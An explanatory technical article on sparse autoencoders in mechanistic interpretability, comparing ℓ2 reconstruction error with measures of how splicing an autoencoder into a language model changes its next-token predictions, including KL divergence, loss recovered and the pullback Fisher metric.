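# Training sparse autoencoders: ℓ2 reconstruction error versus preserving the model's predictions

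## What does a sparse autoencoder optimise, and how is its effect on the model measured?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network carries out, use SAEs mostly on language models. They hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name, so that a list of the active directions gives a readable account of what the model represents at a given point in a text.

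A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Along the way it computes vectors called activations. The most important is the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still often used in this research, the residual stream has 768 coordinates.

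Single coordinates are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated concepts. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise the standard explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a representation with $n$ dimensions encodes far more than $n$ concepts, each as its own direction. These directions can overlap without much interference because only a few concepts are active on any one input. If this is right, we should look for many more directions than there are dimensions, with each activation using only a handful of them.

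### The autoencoder and its loss

To get training data, a researcher runs the language model over a large body of text and stores the activation vectors from one layer. The autoencoder is then trained on the stored vectors, without further use of the language model. The experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used 5 to 50 million vectors computed from the Pile, a public text corpus, and a training run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

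The SAE has two halves. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$ with $M$ entries, most of them zero, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that produces the zeros, and the vectors $d_i$, the columns of the decoder's weight matrix, are the dictionary. A latent is one entry $z_i$ together with its direction $d_i$. Many papers call latents "features", but it is safer to keep that word for the properties that the language model is supposed to represent, since a latent may not capture one. Dictionaries are large. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses 46,080 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2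 small, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trains an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over the stored activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term of the loss is the ℓ2 error, the squared Euclidean distance between the activation and its reconstruction (papers also call it MSE, for mean squared error). The second is a penalty on codes that use too many latents, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. Later work mostly takes its baseline from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), and recent papers such as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still start from the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss. Neither term depends on what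 the language model then does with $x$.

Raw squared distances depend on the scale of the activations, so papers usually divide the ℓ2 error by the error of always guessing the mean activation. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained, and one minus that fraction is the variance explained. The variance explained can be misleadingly high when one direction dominates the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. A few abnormally large activation values in that model put about 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly. They left 33% of the variance in the other directions combined unexplained, roughly 890 times the fraction left unexplained overall.

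### How the code stays sparse

The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. L0 is hard to train on directly because it is based on a count, which changes only in jumps and has zero gradient between them. The three common designs address this problem in different ways.

The oldest design uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and takes for $S$ the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activation values. This penalty pushes latents to zero, but it also reduces the values of those that stay active, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose one latent should have the value 1 and $\lambda$ is 1. The loss is then $(1-z)^2 + z$, whose minimum is at $z = 1/2$, so the SAE reconstructs the vector at half its length even though a perfect reconstruction was available. The L1 penalty can also be made arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction,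 by multiplying the encoder by a small number and dividing the decoder by the same number, as *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) explains. Some implementations prevent this by holding every $d_i$ at length one, and others by weighting each latent in the penalty by the length of its direction.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly and the loss is the ℓ2 error alone. Gao and colleagues adopted this design partly because it removes shrinkage, but they acknowledge that it assigns exactly $k$ latents to every token, even when fewer would suffice.

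JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and its output is zero below the threshold and passes through unchanged above it. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents. The loss on any single activation is flat with respect to the threshold, but the average loss over the data is not, so they estimated the slope of the average from values in a narrow window around the threshold.

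All of these designs trade accuracy against sparsity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* the trade-off was smooth, with no bend in the curve to mark one level of sparsity as correct. Researchers therefore compare methods by their whole curves, which show the best accuracy each method reaches at each L0. Even a perfect curve would prove little by itself, because an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation and reconstruct everything exactly with an L0 of 1, yet explain nothing. Gao and colleagues raise this case, as do Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs; they regard a good curve as necessary but not sufficient.

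### Splicing, and what happens to the predictions

Accuracy on these curves can mean either ℓ2 error or how well the SAE preserves the language model's predictions. To test the predictions, researchers splice the SAE into the model. They run the model on a text up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and run the remaining layers. Then they compare the predictions with those of the original model on the same text.

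The fullest comparison uses the KL divergence. Write $P$ for the original model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ for the distribution after splicing. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary and the natural logarithm gives an answer in nats. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The original distribution comes first and supplies the weights, so the measure depends mainly on tokens that the original model took seriously. The notation in the literature is not uniform. Braun and colleagues write the spliced output first, while *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes their loss as one that takes the original distribution as the reference, which is the direction given here.

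Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "She poured the" the original model gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "milk" 0.4 and "wine" 0.1. With the autoencoder's reconstruction spliced in, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. "Tea" contributes nothing to the KL divergence because its probability has not changed. "Milk" contributes $0.4 \ln 2 \approx 0.277$ and "wine" contributes $0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \approx -0.110$, so the total is about 0.167 nats. Swapping the two distributions would give 0.191 nats, so the direction needs to be stated.

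Papers more often report the increase in cross-entropy (CE) loss. Language models are trained to minimise this loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text in the example continues with "tea", the loss is 0.693 nats both before and after splicing, so the increase is zero, even though the model now gives "wine" a higher probability than "milk". If the text continues with "milk", the loss rises by 0.693 nats. If it continues with "wine", the loss falls by 1.099 nats, so the spliced model scores better than the original on that token.

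Averaging over many tokens partly fixes this. Weighting the three cases by the original model's probabilities gives an average increase of $0 + 0.277 - 0.110 = 0.167$, which is exactly the KL divergence. The two measures would therefore agree in the long run on text whose statistics matched the model's predictions. Real text departs from those predictions, so gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others even when the distribution changes a lot. One defence of CE loss is that shifts among wrong tokens are often noise, which an SAE doesn't need to preserve.

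that reply less convincing where the model is confidently wrong and splicing changes which wrong answer it gives.

GPT-2 small has a CE loss of 3.139 nats on the evaluation text used by Braun and colleagues. Splicing in one of their conventionally trained SAEs at layer 6, with about 69 latents active per token, raised the loss by 0.145 nats.

### Why "loss recovered" flatters

Is 0.145 nats a lot? Many papers answer by putting the number on a scale from 0 to 100%, the loss recovered, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit in their Gated SAE paper to Bricken and colleagues:

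$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The procedure runs the model three times on the same text, which in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens. The first run leaves the model unchanged. The second replaces the activation at the chosen layer with a vector of zeros ("zero ablation"), and the third replaces it with the SAE's reconstruction. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

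Zero ablation is a poor baseline for this score because it raises the loss so much. The residual stream holds everything that the earlier layers have written at a position, including which token is there, so zeroing it leaves the later layers with almost nothing to work on. Suppose that zero ablation reduced GPT-2 small to guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens. Its loss would be 10.8 nats, which is 7.7 more than the clean model's. An SAE that added 0.145 nats would then score 98%. One that added about five times as much, 0.77 nats, would still score 90%, even though the probability of the correct token would typically fall to less than half of what it was.

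Gao and colleagues make the same objection and give a real example. They report in a footnote that their SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on this measure when spliced into GPT-4. Karvonen and colleagues still include the measure in their suite, and Brzozowski and Chung report it beside variance explained. Readers need both the clean loss and the zero-ablation loss to convert a loss-recovered score back into nats.

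### Damage in units of pretraining compute

Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the effect in terms of pretraining compute. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the model's loss falls in a regular way as its developers use more compute. One can therefore work out how much compute would produce an ordinary model with the same loss as the spliced model, then divide by the amount used to pretrain the original. The result was 10% for the SAE that scored 98.2%, so passing GPT-4's residual stream through that SAE at one layer raised the loss to that of a model pretrained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

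The two figures can both be true because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. A tenfold cut in compute then raises loss by only 12%, which is 0.24 nats for a model with a loss of 2.0 nats. For a weaker model with a loss of 4.0 nats, the same 0.24-nat rise is equivalent to cutting compute to about 30% of its original level. Equal increases in CE loss therefore do not mean equal damage across models.

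This measure requires a trustworthy curve for models of the same family, which few people outside the developer have, and an error in the curve's slope changes the result greatly. Because it is calculated from CE loss, it also misses changes in how the model distributes probability among the incorrect tokens. A good score on this or any other measure based on splicing doesn't show that the latents mean anything, since copying the activation unchanged would score perfectly.

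### Trained on one quantity, judged on another

As is typical, *Jumping Ahead* trains SAEs on a loss that combines the ℓ2 error with a sparsity penalty, but judges them mainly by the increase in CE loss after splicing, with variance unexplained as a secondary measure. Braun and colleagues argue that minimising the ℓ2 error is the wrong goal, because a latent that greatly reduces it may do little to explain the model's performance. They propose training on the KL divergence through the frozen model instead, which they call end-to-end training. The case for keeping the ℓ2 error is mostly practical, since it takes little compute and needs only stored activations. An SAE that brought it to zero would also leave the predictions unchanged, but no sparse SAE in use does this. The important question is therefore whether an SAE that makes the remaining error small in Euclidean distance also makes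 its effect on the model's predictions small.

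## Why can two errors of equal size have different effects on the model's predictions?

The ℓ2 loss depends only on an error's length, but the error's effect on later layers also depends on its direction. An SAE can therefore reduce its ℓ2 error and still distort the model's predictions more. For small errors, a second-order Taylor expansion of the KL divergence approximates how much an error in each direction changes those predictions.

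### The cost of a small error

Write $h$ for the activation (the $x$ of the earlier formulas) and $\delta = \hat{h} - h$ for the SAE's error. The remaining layers turn $h$ into a vector of logits $z$, with one number for each token in the vocabulary. (From here on $z$ means the logits and no longer the SAE's code.) The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = e^{\,z_v - A(z)}, \qquad A(z) = \ln \sum_w e^{z_w}.$$

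Suppose the error shifts the logits by $\Delta z$. Putting the old and new probabilities into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$D_{\text{KL}} = A(z+\Delta z) - A(z) - \sum_v p_v\,\Delta z_v .$$

This identity is exact, and Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, take it as the starting point for a geometry in which two vectors are close if they lead to similar output distributions. The derivative of $A$ with respect to $z_v$ is $p_v$, so the last term removes the linear part of the change in $A$. The first surviving term is quadratic, with the second derivatives of $A$ as its coefficients. They form the matrix $\Sigma = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, so

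$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta z^\top \Sigma\, \Delta z = \tfrac12\, \text{Var}_p(\Delta z).$$

The expression on the right is half the variance of the logit shifts when tokens are drawn with the original model's probabilities. In the earlier "She poured the" example, the logit of "tea" does not change, that of "milk" falls by 0.693 and that of "wine" rises by 1.099. Half the variance is 0.142 nats, which is fairly close to the true KL divergence of 0.167 nats even though the error triples one token's probability. For small errors, swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence changes only the cubic and higher terms.

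The last step goes from logits back to the activation. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $\partial z_v / \partial h_i$, which has 50,257 rows and 768 columns in GPT-2 small. To first order $\Delta z = J\delta$, and therefore

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top G(h)\, \delta, \qquad G(h) = J^\top \Sigma\, J .$$

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove this formula up to a remainder that shrinks as the cube of the error's length. They study steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change what the model does, but the formula applies to any small change, including an SAE's error. $\Sigma$ is the Fisher information matrix of the output distribution, and the two factors of $J$ pull it back from the logits to the activation, so $G$ is usually called the pullback Fisher metric, or predictive metric for short. The ℓ2 loss has the same form,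 but with the identity matrix in place of $G$ and without the factor of one half.

If the text continues with token $y$, the change in CE loss on that single token also has a linear term, $\sum_v p_v \Delta z_v - \Delta z_y$. For small errors, this term can be much larger than the quadratic term, and it causes the cancelling gains and losses described earlier.

### Errors that cost nothing

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the predictions, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Any error that $J$ maps to such a uniform shift, or to zero, therefore has no effect on the predictions to first order. In GPT-2, one such error is adding the same number to every coordinate of the residual stream. Every attention and feed-forward block, as well as the final output step, starts with a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so adding 5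 to all 768 of them leaves every prediction unchanged, apart from rounding. The ℓ2 loss still penalises this error as much as any other error of the same size.

Errors in many more directions have a small but nonzero effect on the predictions. If an error raises one token's logit by $\varepsilon$ and leaves the others alone, the variance formula gives an effect of $\tfrac12\, p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 0.001 for one with probability 0.001, so the same shift has about 250 times less effect when the token is the unlikely one. At any point in a text, most of the vocabulary has a probability of 0.001 or less, so an error can change the logits of thousands of unlikely tokens with little effect on the predictions.

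A model with two output tokens and a two-dimensional activation is enough to show both effects. Let the logit of the first token relative to the second be $z = 2h_1$, so the second coordinate plays no part in the output. The Jacobian is $(2, 0)$, and with only two tokens $\Sigma$ reduces to the number $p(1-p)$. Hence

$$G(h) = \begin{pmatrix} 4p(1-p) & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $h = (0,0)$, both tokens have probability ½ and the upper-left entry of the matrix is 1. For the error $(0.5, 0)$, the predicted KL divergence is 0.125 nats and the true value is 0.120. The error $(0, 0.5)$ has the same ℓ2 error, 0.25, but does not change the model's predictions.

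At $h = (2, 0)$, the logit is 4, the first token has probability 0.982, and the entry falls to 0.071. The error $(0.5, 0)$ has the same length and direction as before, but it now produces a KL divergence of only about 0.007 nats, some 18 times less. The model is already nearly certain of the first token, and the error makes it slightly more certain.

### Why the cost changes from token to token

In this example $J$ is constant and only the probabilities change. In a transformer, $J$ also changes with $h$ because the later layers are nonlinear. An error in a given direction may therefore change the predictions a lot at one token and hardly at all at the next.

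Park and colleagues explain that when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, the metric $\Sigma$ at the last hidden vector covers only the variation among those tokens. In their example, the plausible next words are "father" and "uncle". A small shift in the male-to-female direction lowers both logits by about the same amount and raises the logit of "mother", which has almost no probability to begin with, so the predictions barely change. In a context where "father" and "mother" are both likely, the same shift would move probability between them. Because the effect depends on the context, reweighting the coordinates in the same way for all tokens can correct only the part of the problem that all tokens have in common.

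Park and colleagues work with the last layer, where $J$ is just the fixed matrix that converts the final vector to logits. Researchers usually place SAEs earlier, and there the formula needs one more extension. Attention lets later positions read the residual stream at earlier ones, so an error at position $t$ can alter the predictions at $t$ and at every position after it. Splicing also introduces an error $\delta_t$ at every position at once. With $J_{st}$ for the derivatives of the logits at position $s$ with respect to the activation at position $t$, the total cost over a text is

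$$\sum_s D_{\text{KL}}^{(s)} \approx \tfrac12 \sum_s \text{Var}_{p_s}\!\Big(\sum_{t \le s} J_{st}\,\delta_t\Big).$$

Errors at different positions can reinforce or cancel each other in the inner sum. The outer sum matters because much of what a transformer computes at one token is used at later tokens. In a biography, for example, the vector at the surname may hold the person's profession, which has little effect on the prediction of the next word but a large effect on the prediction of a word twenty positions later. A metric based only on the next-token distribution, as in the steering work of Wang and colleagues, would barely penalize an error in that information.

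### How a limited budget turns this into different latents

An SAE has a limited dictionary and few active latents, so it has to leave out some of the information in the model's activations. Training it to minimize ℓ2 error can leave out different information than training it to preserve the model's predictions.

Suppose an activation has two independent components with mean zero, $a$ with variance 9 and $b$ with variance 1. The difference between two output tokens' logits is $0.1a + b$, and both tokens have probabilities near ½. Suppose also that the SAE can use only one latent, which can be positive or negative. If the latent tracks $a$, the SAE loses $b$ and the average ℓ2 error is 1. If it tracks $b$, the SAE loses $a$ and the average error is 9. Minimising the ℓ2 loss therefore means tracking $a$.

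The effect on the predictions ranks them the other way round. Near $p = ½$, a logit error $e$ costs about $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot e^2$. Losing $b$ gives an average $e^2$ of 1 and a cost of 0.125 nats. Losing $a$ gives an average of $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$ and a cost of 0.011 nats, about eleven times less. (Holding $p$ at ½ throughout overstates both costs somewhat.)

| What the latent tracks | Average ℓ2 error | Variance explained | Approximate KL cost |
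|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 90% | 0.125 nats |
| $b$ | 9 | 10% | 0.011 nats |
| $0.1a + b$ | 8.9 | 11% | 0 |

When error is measured by ℓ2, the benefit of representing a component is generally its variance, whereas the predictive metric multiplies that variance by the output's sensitivity to the component. An autoencoder trained on ℓ2 can therefore represent a component that varies a lot but hardly affects the output instead of one that varies little but affects it greatly. Braun and colleagues object to the ℓ2 loss for this reason.

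The last row of the table shows that preserving the predictions has a drawback too. A latent that tracks the sum $0.1a + b$, with its decoder direction along $(0.1, 1)$, preserves the predictions perfectly, but it recovers neither component and leaves 89% of the variance unexplained. If a researcher wanted to find $a$ and $b$, training on the ℓ2 loss would have recovered one of them and training on the predictive loss neither. The example supports the claim that ℓ2 is a poor guide to effects on the output, but the mathematics doesn't establish whether the output is the right thing to preserve when the aim is to understand the model.

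### When the ℓ2 error would be enough

If the ℓ2 error were close to zero, the choice of metric would hardly matter, because the error's local effect on the predictions is at most half the largest eigenvalue of $G$ times $\|\delta\|^2$. This bound is loose for the errors that sparse SAEs leave, because the largest eigenvalue describes only the most sensitive direction.

The other sufficient condition is that $G$ be proportional to the identity matrix, $G = cI$. The KL divergence is then $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\delta\|^2$, which doesn't depend on the direction of the error. The constant $c$ must also be the same at every token. If it varied, ℓ2 would weight directions correctly but give too much weight to tokens where the prediction is insensitive to error.

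There is no general reason to expect $G = cI$. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) points out that a model's behaviour does not single out any coordinate system for its activations. If we stretched one coordinate a hundredfold at some layer and shrank it again before the next layer used it, every prediction would stay the same. The ℓ2 loss on that coordinate would grow ten-thousandfold while the KL divergence stayed the same, and an SAE trained on the stretched activations would devote much of its dictionary to that coordinate. Training might still have left real networks in coordinates where an error's length is a reasonable guide to its effect on predictions, so we need to measure whether it has.

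Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly at four layers of GPT-2 small and compared it with the nearest multiple of the identity. At every layer, the difference was more than 97% as large as $G$ itself, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. A model that responded equally to 45 of the 768 directions and not at all to the rest would give about 97%. The median effective rank, a soft count of the directions that matter, was between 2% and 17% of the dimension, depending on the layer. The ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue was around ten million. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they report effective ranks below 0.2% of 4,096 dimensions at early and middle layers, but their approximation for these models kept only 50 directions, so the effective rank could not have exceeded 1.2%. All the contexts came from tests on verb endings, such as "run" against "runs", with 50 contexts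 for each layer of GPT-2. A broader sample might change the numbers, though hardly enough to bring $G$ close to a multiple of the identity.

The practical harm can be far smaller than the ratio of ten million might suggest. In one test, Wang and colleagues steered GPT-2 small towards a target verb form twice, once with $G$ and once with the identity in its place, and compared the side effects on unrelated tokens at equal steering success. The median KL divergence on those tokens was 1.30 times higher with the identity. It was 1.79 times higher on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 times higher on Qwen3-8B at the early and middle layers. By their analysis, the gain from using $G$ depends on how the intended direction is spread over the eigenvectors of $G$, and it is small when that direction lines up with a single eigenvector.

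Something similar should hold for SAEs. If the errors of two SAEs pointed in random directions, each would change the predictions by about $\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2$ times the average eigenvalue of $G$, and the SAE with the lower ℓ2 error would usually change them less, even though $G$ is far from the identity. The ℓ2 ranking fails when the SAEs leave out different kinds of thing, as in the example with $a$ and $b$. The shape of $G$ therefore makes a discrepancy possible, but its size depends on the directions of real SAE errors and has to be measured with splicing experiments. It should also depend on depth. Picozzi found that the advantage of using $G$ over Euclidean distance was largest at early and middle layers and smaller towards the output. In the 8B models of Wang and colleagues, the advantage was no longer significant at the deepest layers they tested.

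### Two mismatches that are easy to confuse

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) names this problem the objective-metric mismatch. An SAE that minimises Euclidean error need not preserve distances measured by changes in the model's predictions. The paper distinguishes this from a basis-manifold mismatch, which concerns the dictionary instead of the loss. Activations may lie along curved surfaces, as when a model represents the days of the week around a circle. An SAE approximates each activation by a sum of a few straight directions, and near any one point such a sum can match the surface only as well as a flat plane does. The gap between the plane and the surface grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from that point.

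Their experiments are about the curved surfaces. They took 844 publicly released SAEs from all 68 layers of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and asked why ℓ2 error falls quickly with dictionary size at some layers and slowly at others. Curvature was the best single predictor of this difference in both models. In the 9B model, it accounted for 87% of the variation between layers when they predicted each layer from the others. Because curvature and other geometric properties rise and fall together in real models, they also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary each property separately. On these surfaces, the number of dimensions mostly determined how fast error fell with dictionary size, while curvature was the better predictor of how much error remained at the largest size. The SAEs reconstructed exactly flat surfaces with almost no error.

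Zaher and colleagues define $G$ and use it to motivate their study, but they do not compute it, because that would require the Jacobian at every activation, which they consider too much computation at this scale. They measure all errors and curvatures with the Euclidean metric. Their results are therefore evidence that flat dictionaries fit curved data poorly, but do not indicate how much the ℓ2 loss misdirects an SAE.

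Training an SAE on a predictive loss changes which errors it avoids, but its dictionary is still a set of straight directions, so it can't fully reconstruct activations that lie on a curved surface. At best, the remaining error moves to directions that don't affect the output. A dictionary with curved elements might fit the activations better, but training it to minimise ℓ2 error would still penalise errors of equal length equally, whatever their effect on the predictions. Curvature also depends on the metric, as Zaher and colleagues note. A surface that bends sharply under the Euclidean metric may bend very little when distance is measured by changes in the predictions, so a layer that is hard to reconstruct by their measure could be easier to reconstruct when the goal is to preserve the predictions.

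### Does the formula predict real changes?

Picozzi first tested the prediction on small changes to the activations of 11 models from six families, at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth. Over 99 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi did not fit any part of the prediction to the results.

The test most relevant to SAEs used one TopK SAE at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, a small open model. Picozzi chose latents on one set of 18 contexts and tested them on another 18 groups of contexts, where 57 of them were active. Each of the 303 trials set one active latent to zero. This shifts the activation by a known vector $\Delta h$, so the formula predicts a KL divergence of $\tfrac12 \Delta h^\top G\, \Delta h$ before the altered model is run. The rank correlation between predicted and measured KL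 divergence was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for the simplest alternative predictor, the latent's activation value. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.069 to 0.136.

The near-perfect correlation is good evidence that the quadratic formula captures the effect of removing a single latent. If the decoder directions have length one, as is common, a latent's activation value is the Euclidean length of the change caused by removing it, so the comparison figure shows that length alone also ranked the ablations rather well. One likely reason is that the latents differed widely in activation value. The effect on the predictions grows with the square of the length, so large differences in length can outweigh differences in direction. When two SAEs have similar ℓ2 errors, any difference in how they affect the predictions must come from the directions of their errors.

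Predictive cost measures change across the whole output distribution, so a low value does not show that a particular behaviour is unaffected. In the same experiment, Picozzi tried to predict each latent's effect on a chosen contrast between tokens. Attribution patching, which multiplies a latent's activation by the gradient of the quantity of interest, had a correlation of 0.987 with the size of that effect. The ratio of squared effect to predictive cost had a correlation of only 0.525, but it was better at identifying latents whose effect was confined to the chosen tokens.

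This result comes from one SAE at one layer of one model, in a single-author preprint. The experiment also removed things that the SAE did represent, whereas the reconstruction error is the sum of everything it failed to represent. That error may point in very different directions from the latents. It is present at every position in the text and is usually much larger than one latent's contribution.

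### Large errors

The quadratic formula can be badly wrong for errors of that size. In the two-token model at $h = (2,0)$, it gives a KL divergence of 0.141 nats for an error of length 2, whether the error raises or lowers $h_1$. If the error raises $h_1$, the first token becomes even more probable and the true divergence is 0.054 nats. If it lowers $h_1$, the prediction drops from near certainty to an even split and the divergence is 0.603 nats. The formula uses only the sensitivity at the starting point, where the prediction is nearly certain, but the sensitivity rises sharply as $h_1$ falls toward 0.

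Real models depart from the quadratic approximation in several ways. Picozzi predicted the ratio of the output disturbance caused by a Euclidean intervention to that caused by one guided by $G$, for three sizes of intervention. The measured ratio averaged 0.918 of the predicted ratio at the smallest size, 0.860 at the middle size and 0.755 at the largest. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) measured KL divergence along the error directions of actual SAEs over a range of lengths. The divergence typically stayed nearly flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. A quadratic curve fitted near zero would underestimate the KL divergence beyond the flat part.

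A possible explanation is that the residual stream contains regions within which the output hardly changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's and found such regions in trained models but not in randomly initialised ones. The boundaries between regions grew sharper with training and with model size. Inside a region, $G$ is small in most directions, and an SAE error that stays inside has little effect on the predictions. Two errors that are equally small under $G$ can still have very different effects if only one of them crosses a boundary, because $G$ depends only on the model's behaviour very close to $h$.

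Direction still matters for changes too large for the quadratic formula to describe, so errors with the same ℓ2 size can still affect predictions differently. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotated activations towards various directions while keeping their length fixed, which separates the effect of direction from that of length. The models were more sensitive along some directions than others, and the main results held when the response was measured by the KL divergence of the output. For an error as large as a typical SAE's, the dependable way to measure the effect on predictions is to splice the reconstruction into the model and see how its output changes.

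## Does a lower ℓ2 error mean less damage to the model's predictions?

When SAEs differ only in size, a lower ℓ2 error means less damage. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with different numbers of latents but the same L0, and spliced each one into the language model. The KL divergence followed a power law in the ℓ2 error, so each halving of the error cut the KL divergence by the same factor. The increase in CE loss also followed a power law. For SAEs of the same design, the ℓ2 error is therefore enough to tell whether a larger dictionary will disturb the model less, without splicing it in.

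The relation between ℓ2 error and CE loss depends on the SAE's design. At the same L0 and ℓ2 error, TopK SAEs raised GPT-2 small's CE loss less than SAEs with other activation functions, and their advantage over older designs was larger in CE loss than in ℓ2 error. Shrinkage accounts for some of that advantage. Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, kept the decoder and each activation's set of active latents fixed, and re-optimised only the latents' values. In the ReLU SAEs, the values mostly rose, as expected if the L1 penalty had pushed them too low, and both ℓ2 error and CE loss improved. This closed only part of the gap to TopK, so the rest must come from which latents were active or from the decoder directions.

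Changing an SAE after training can also break the relation between ℓ2 error and downstream loss. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with one value of $k$ and then ran them with larger ones. The ℓ2 error kept falling when $k$ was slightly above its training value, but became much worse as $k$ increased further, while the downstream loss worsened less. The ℓ2 error can therefore rank SAEs of one design that differ in size, but it can mislead researchers who also use it to choose between designs.

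### Random noise of the same length

An experiment from March 2024 tested whether errors of equal ℓ2 size have equal effects on GPT-2 small's predictions. For each activation $x$, it measured the distance $\varepsilon$ to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, then chose a random point at the same distance from $x$, with every direction equally likely. It replaced $x$ with each of the two points in turn, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions.

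The experiment used publicly released SAEs with 24,576 latents, trained on the residual stream at each layer. It ran on about 2 million tokens of text in 16,000 sequences. At every layer, the reconstruction changed the predictions more than the random point did. Its average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times higher, depending on the layer, and its increase in CE loss was 2 to 4 times higher. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the difference did not come from a few extreme tokens.

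For SAEs trained on attention head outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The smaller gap makes sense because an attention SAE replaces only one layer's contribution.

One possible cause of the damage was shrinkage, since the reconstructions were shorter than the original activations. Rescaling each original activation to the length of its reconstruction, without changing its direction, gave a KL divergence of almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction back to the original length slightly increased its KL divergence. The damage therefore came almost entirely from the reconstruction's direction rather than its length.

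SAE errors might also do more damage because they are similar at neighbouring tokens and add up, while independent random errors partly cancel. To test this, the experiment replaced the activation at position 32 alone and measured the KL divergence over the next 16 tokens, averaged across 16,000 contexts. The effects were smaller overall, but the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random point at both that token and the next. This did not hold for the next token when the replacement was at the last layer.

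The results vary widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. For single activations at layer 6, the experiment drew 500 random points at the same distance from the activation as the SAE's reconstruction, and compared their KL divergences with the reconstruction's. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, and others did far more. The size of this gap had no correlation with the token's frequency, so rare words don't explain the bad cases. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers, which suggests that SAEs consistently do worse in certain contexts.

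### Was random noise a fair comparison?

Researchers disputed whether these results revealed a fault in the SAEs or in the noise. If the fault is in the SAEs, they systematically lose information that the model uses, and lowering the ℓ2 error further might not bring it back. The sparsity penalty could cause this loss. GPT-2's representation of a token's position takes up about 20 dimensions, so an SAE would need around 20 active latents to record the position accurately, before representing anything about the words. An SAE with a limited number of active latents will leave some of that out. Random noise blurs everything slightly, which the model may tolerate better than losing one piece of information completely.

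Critics replied that isotropic noise, which treats all directions alike, was too weak a baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model probably ignores many of the directions in which they hardly vary. Most of the isotropic noise lies in those directions, where it does little harm. An SAE error is the difference between a real activation and an approximation of it, so it is more likely to lie in directions the model uses.

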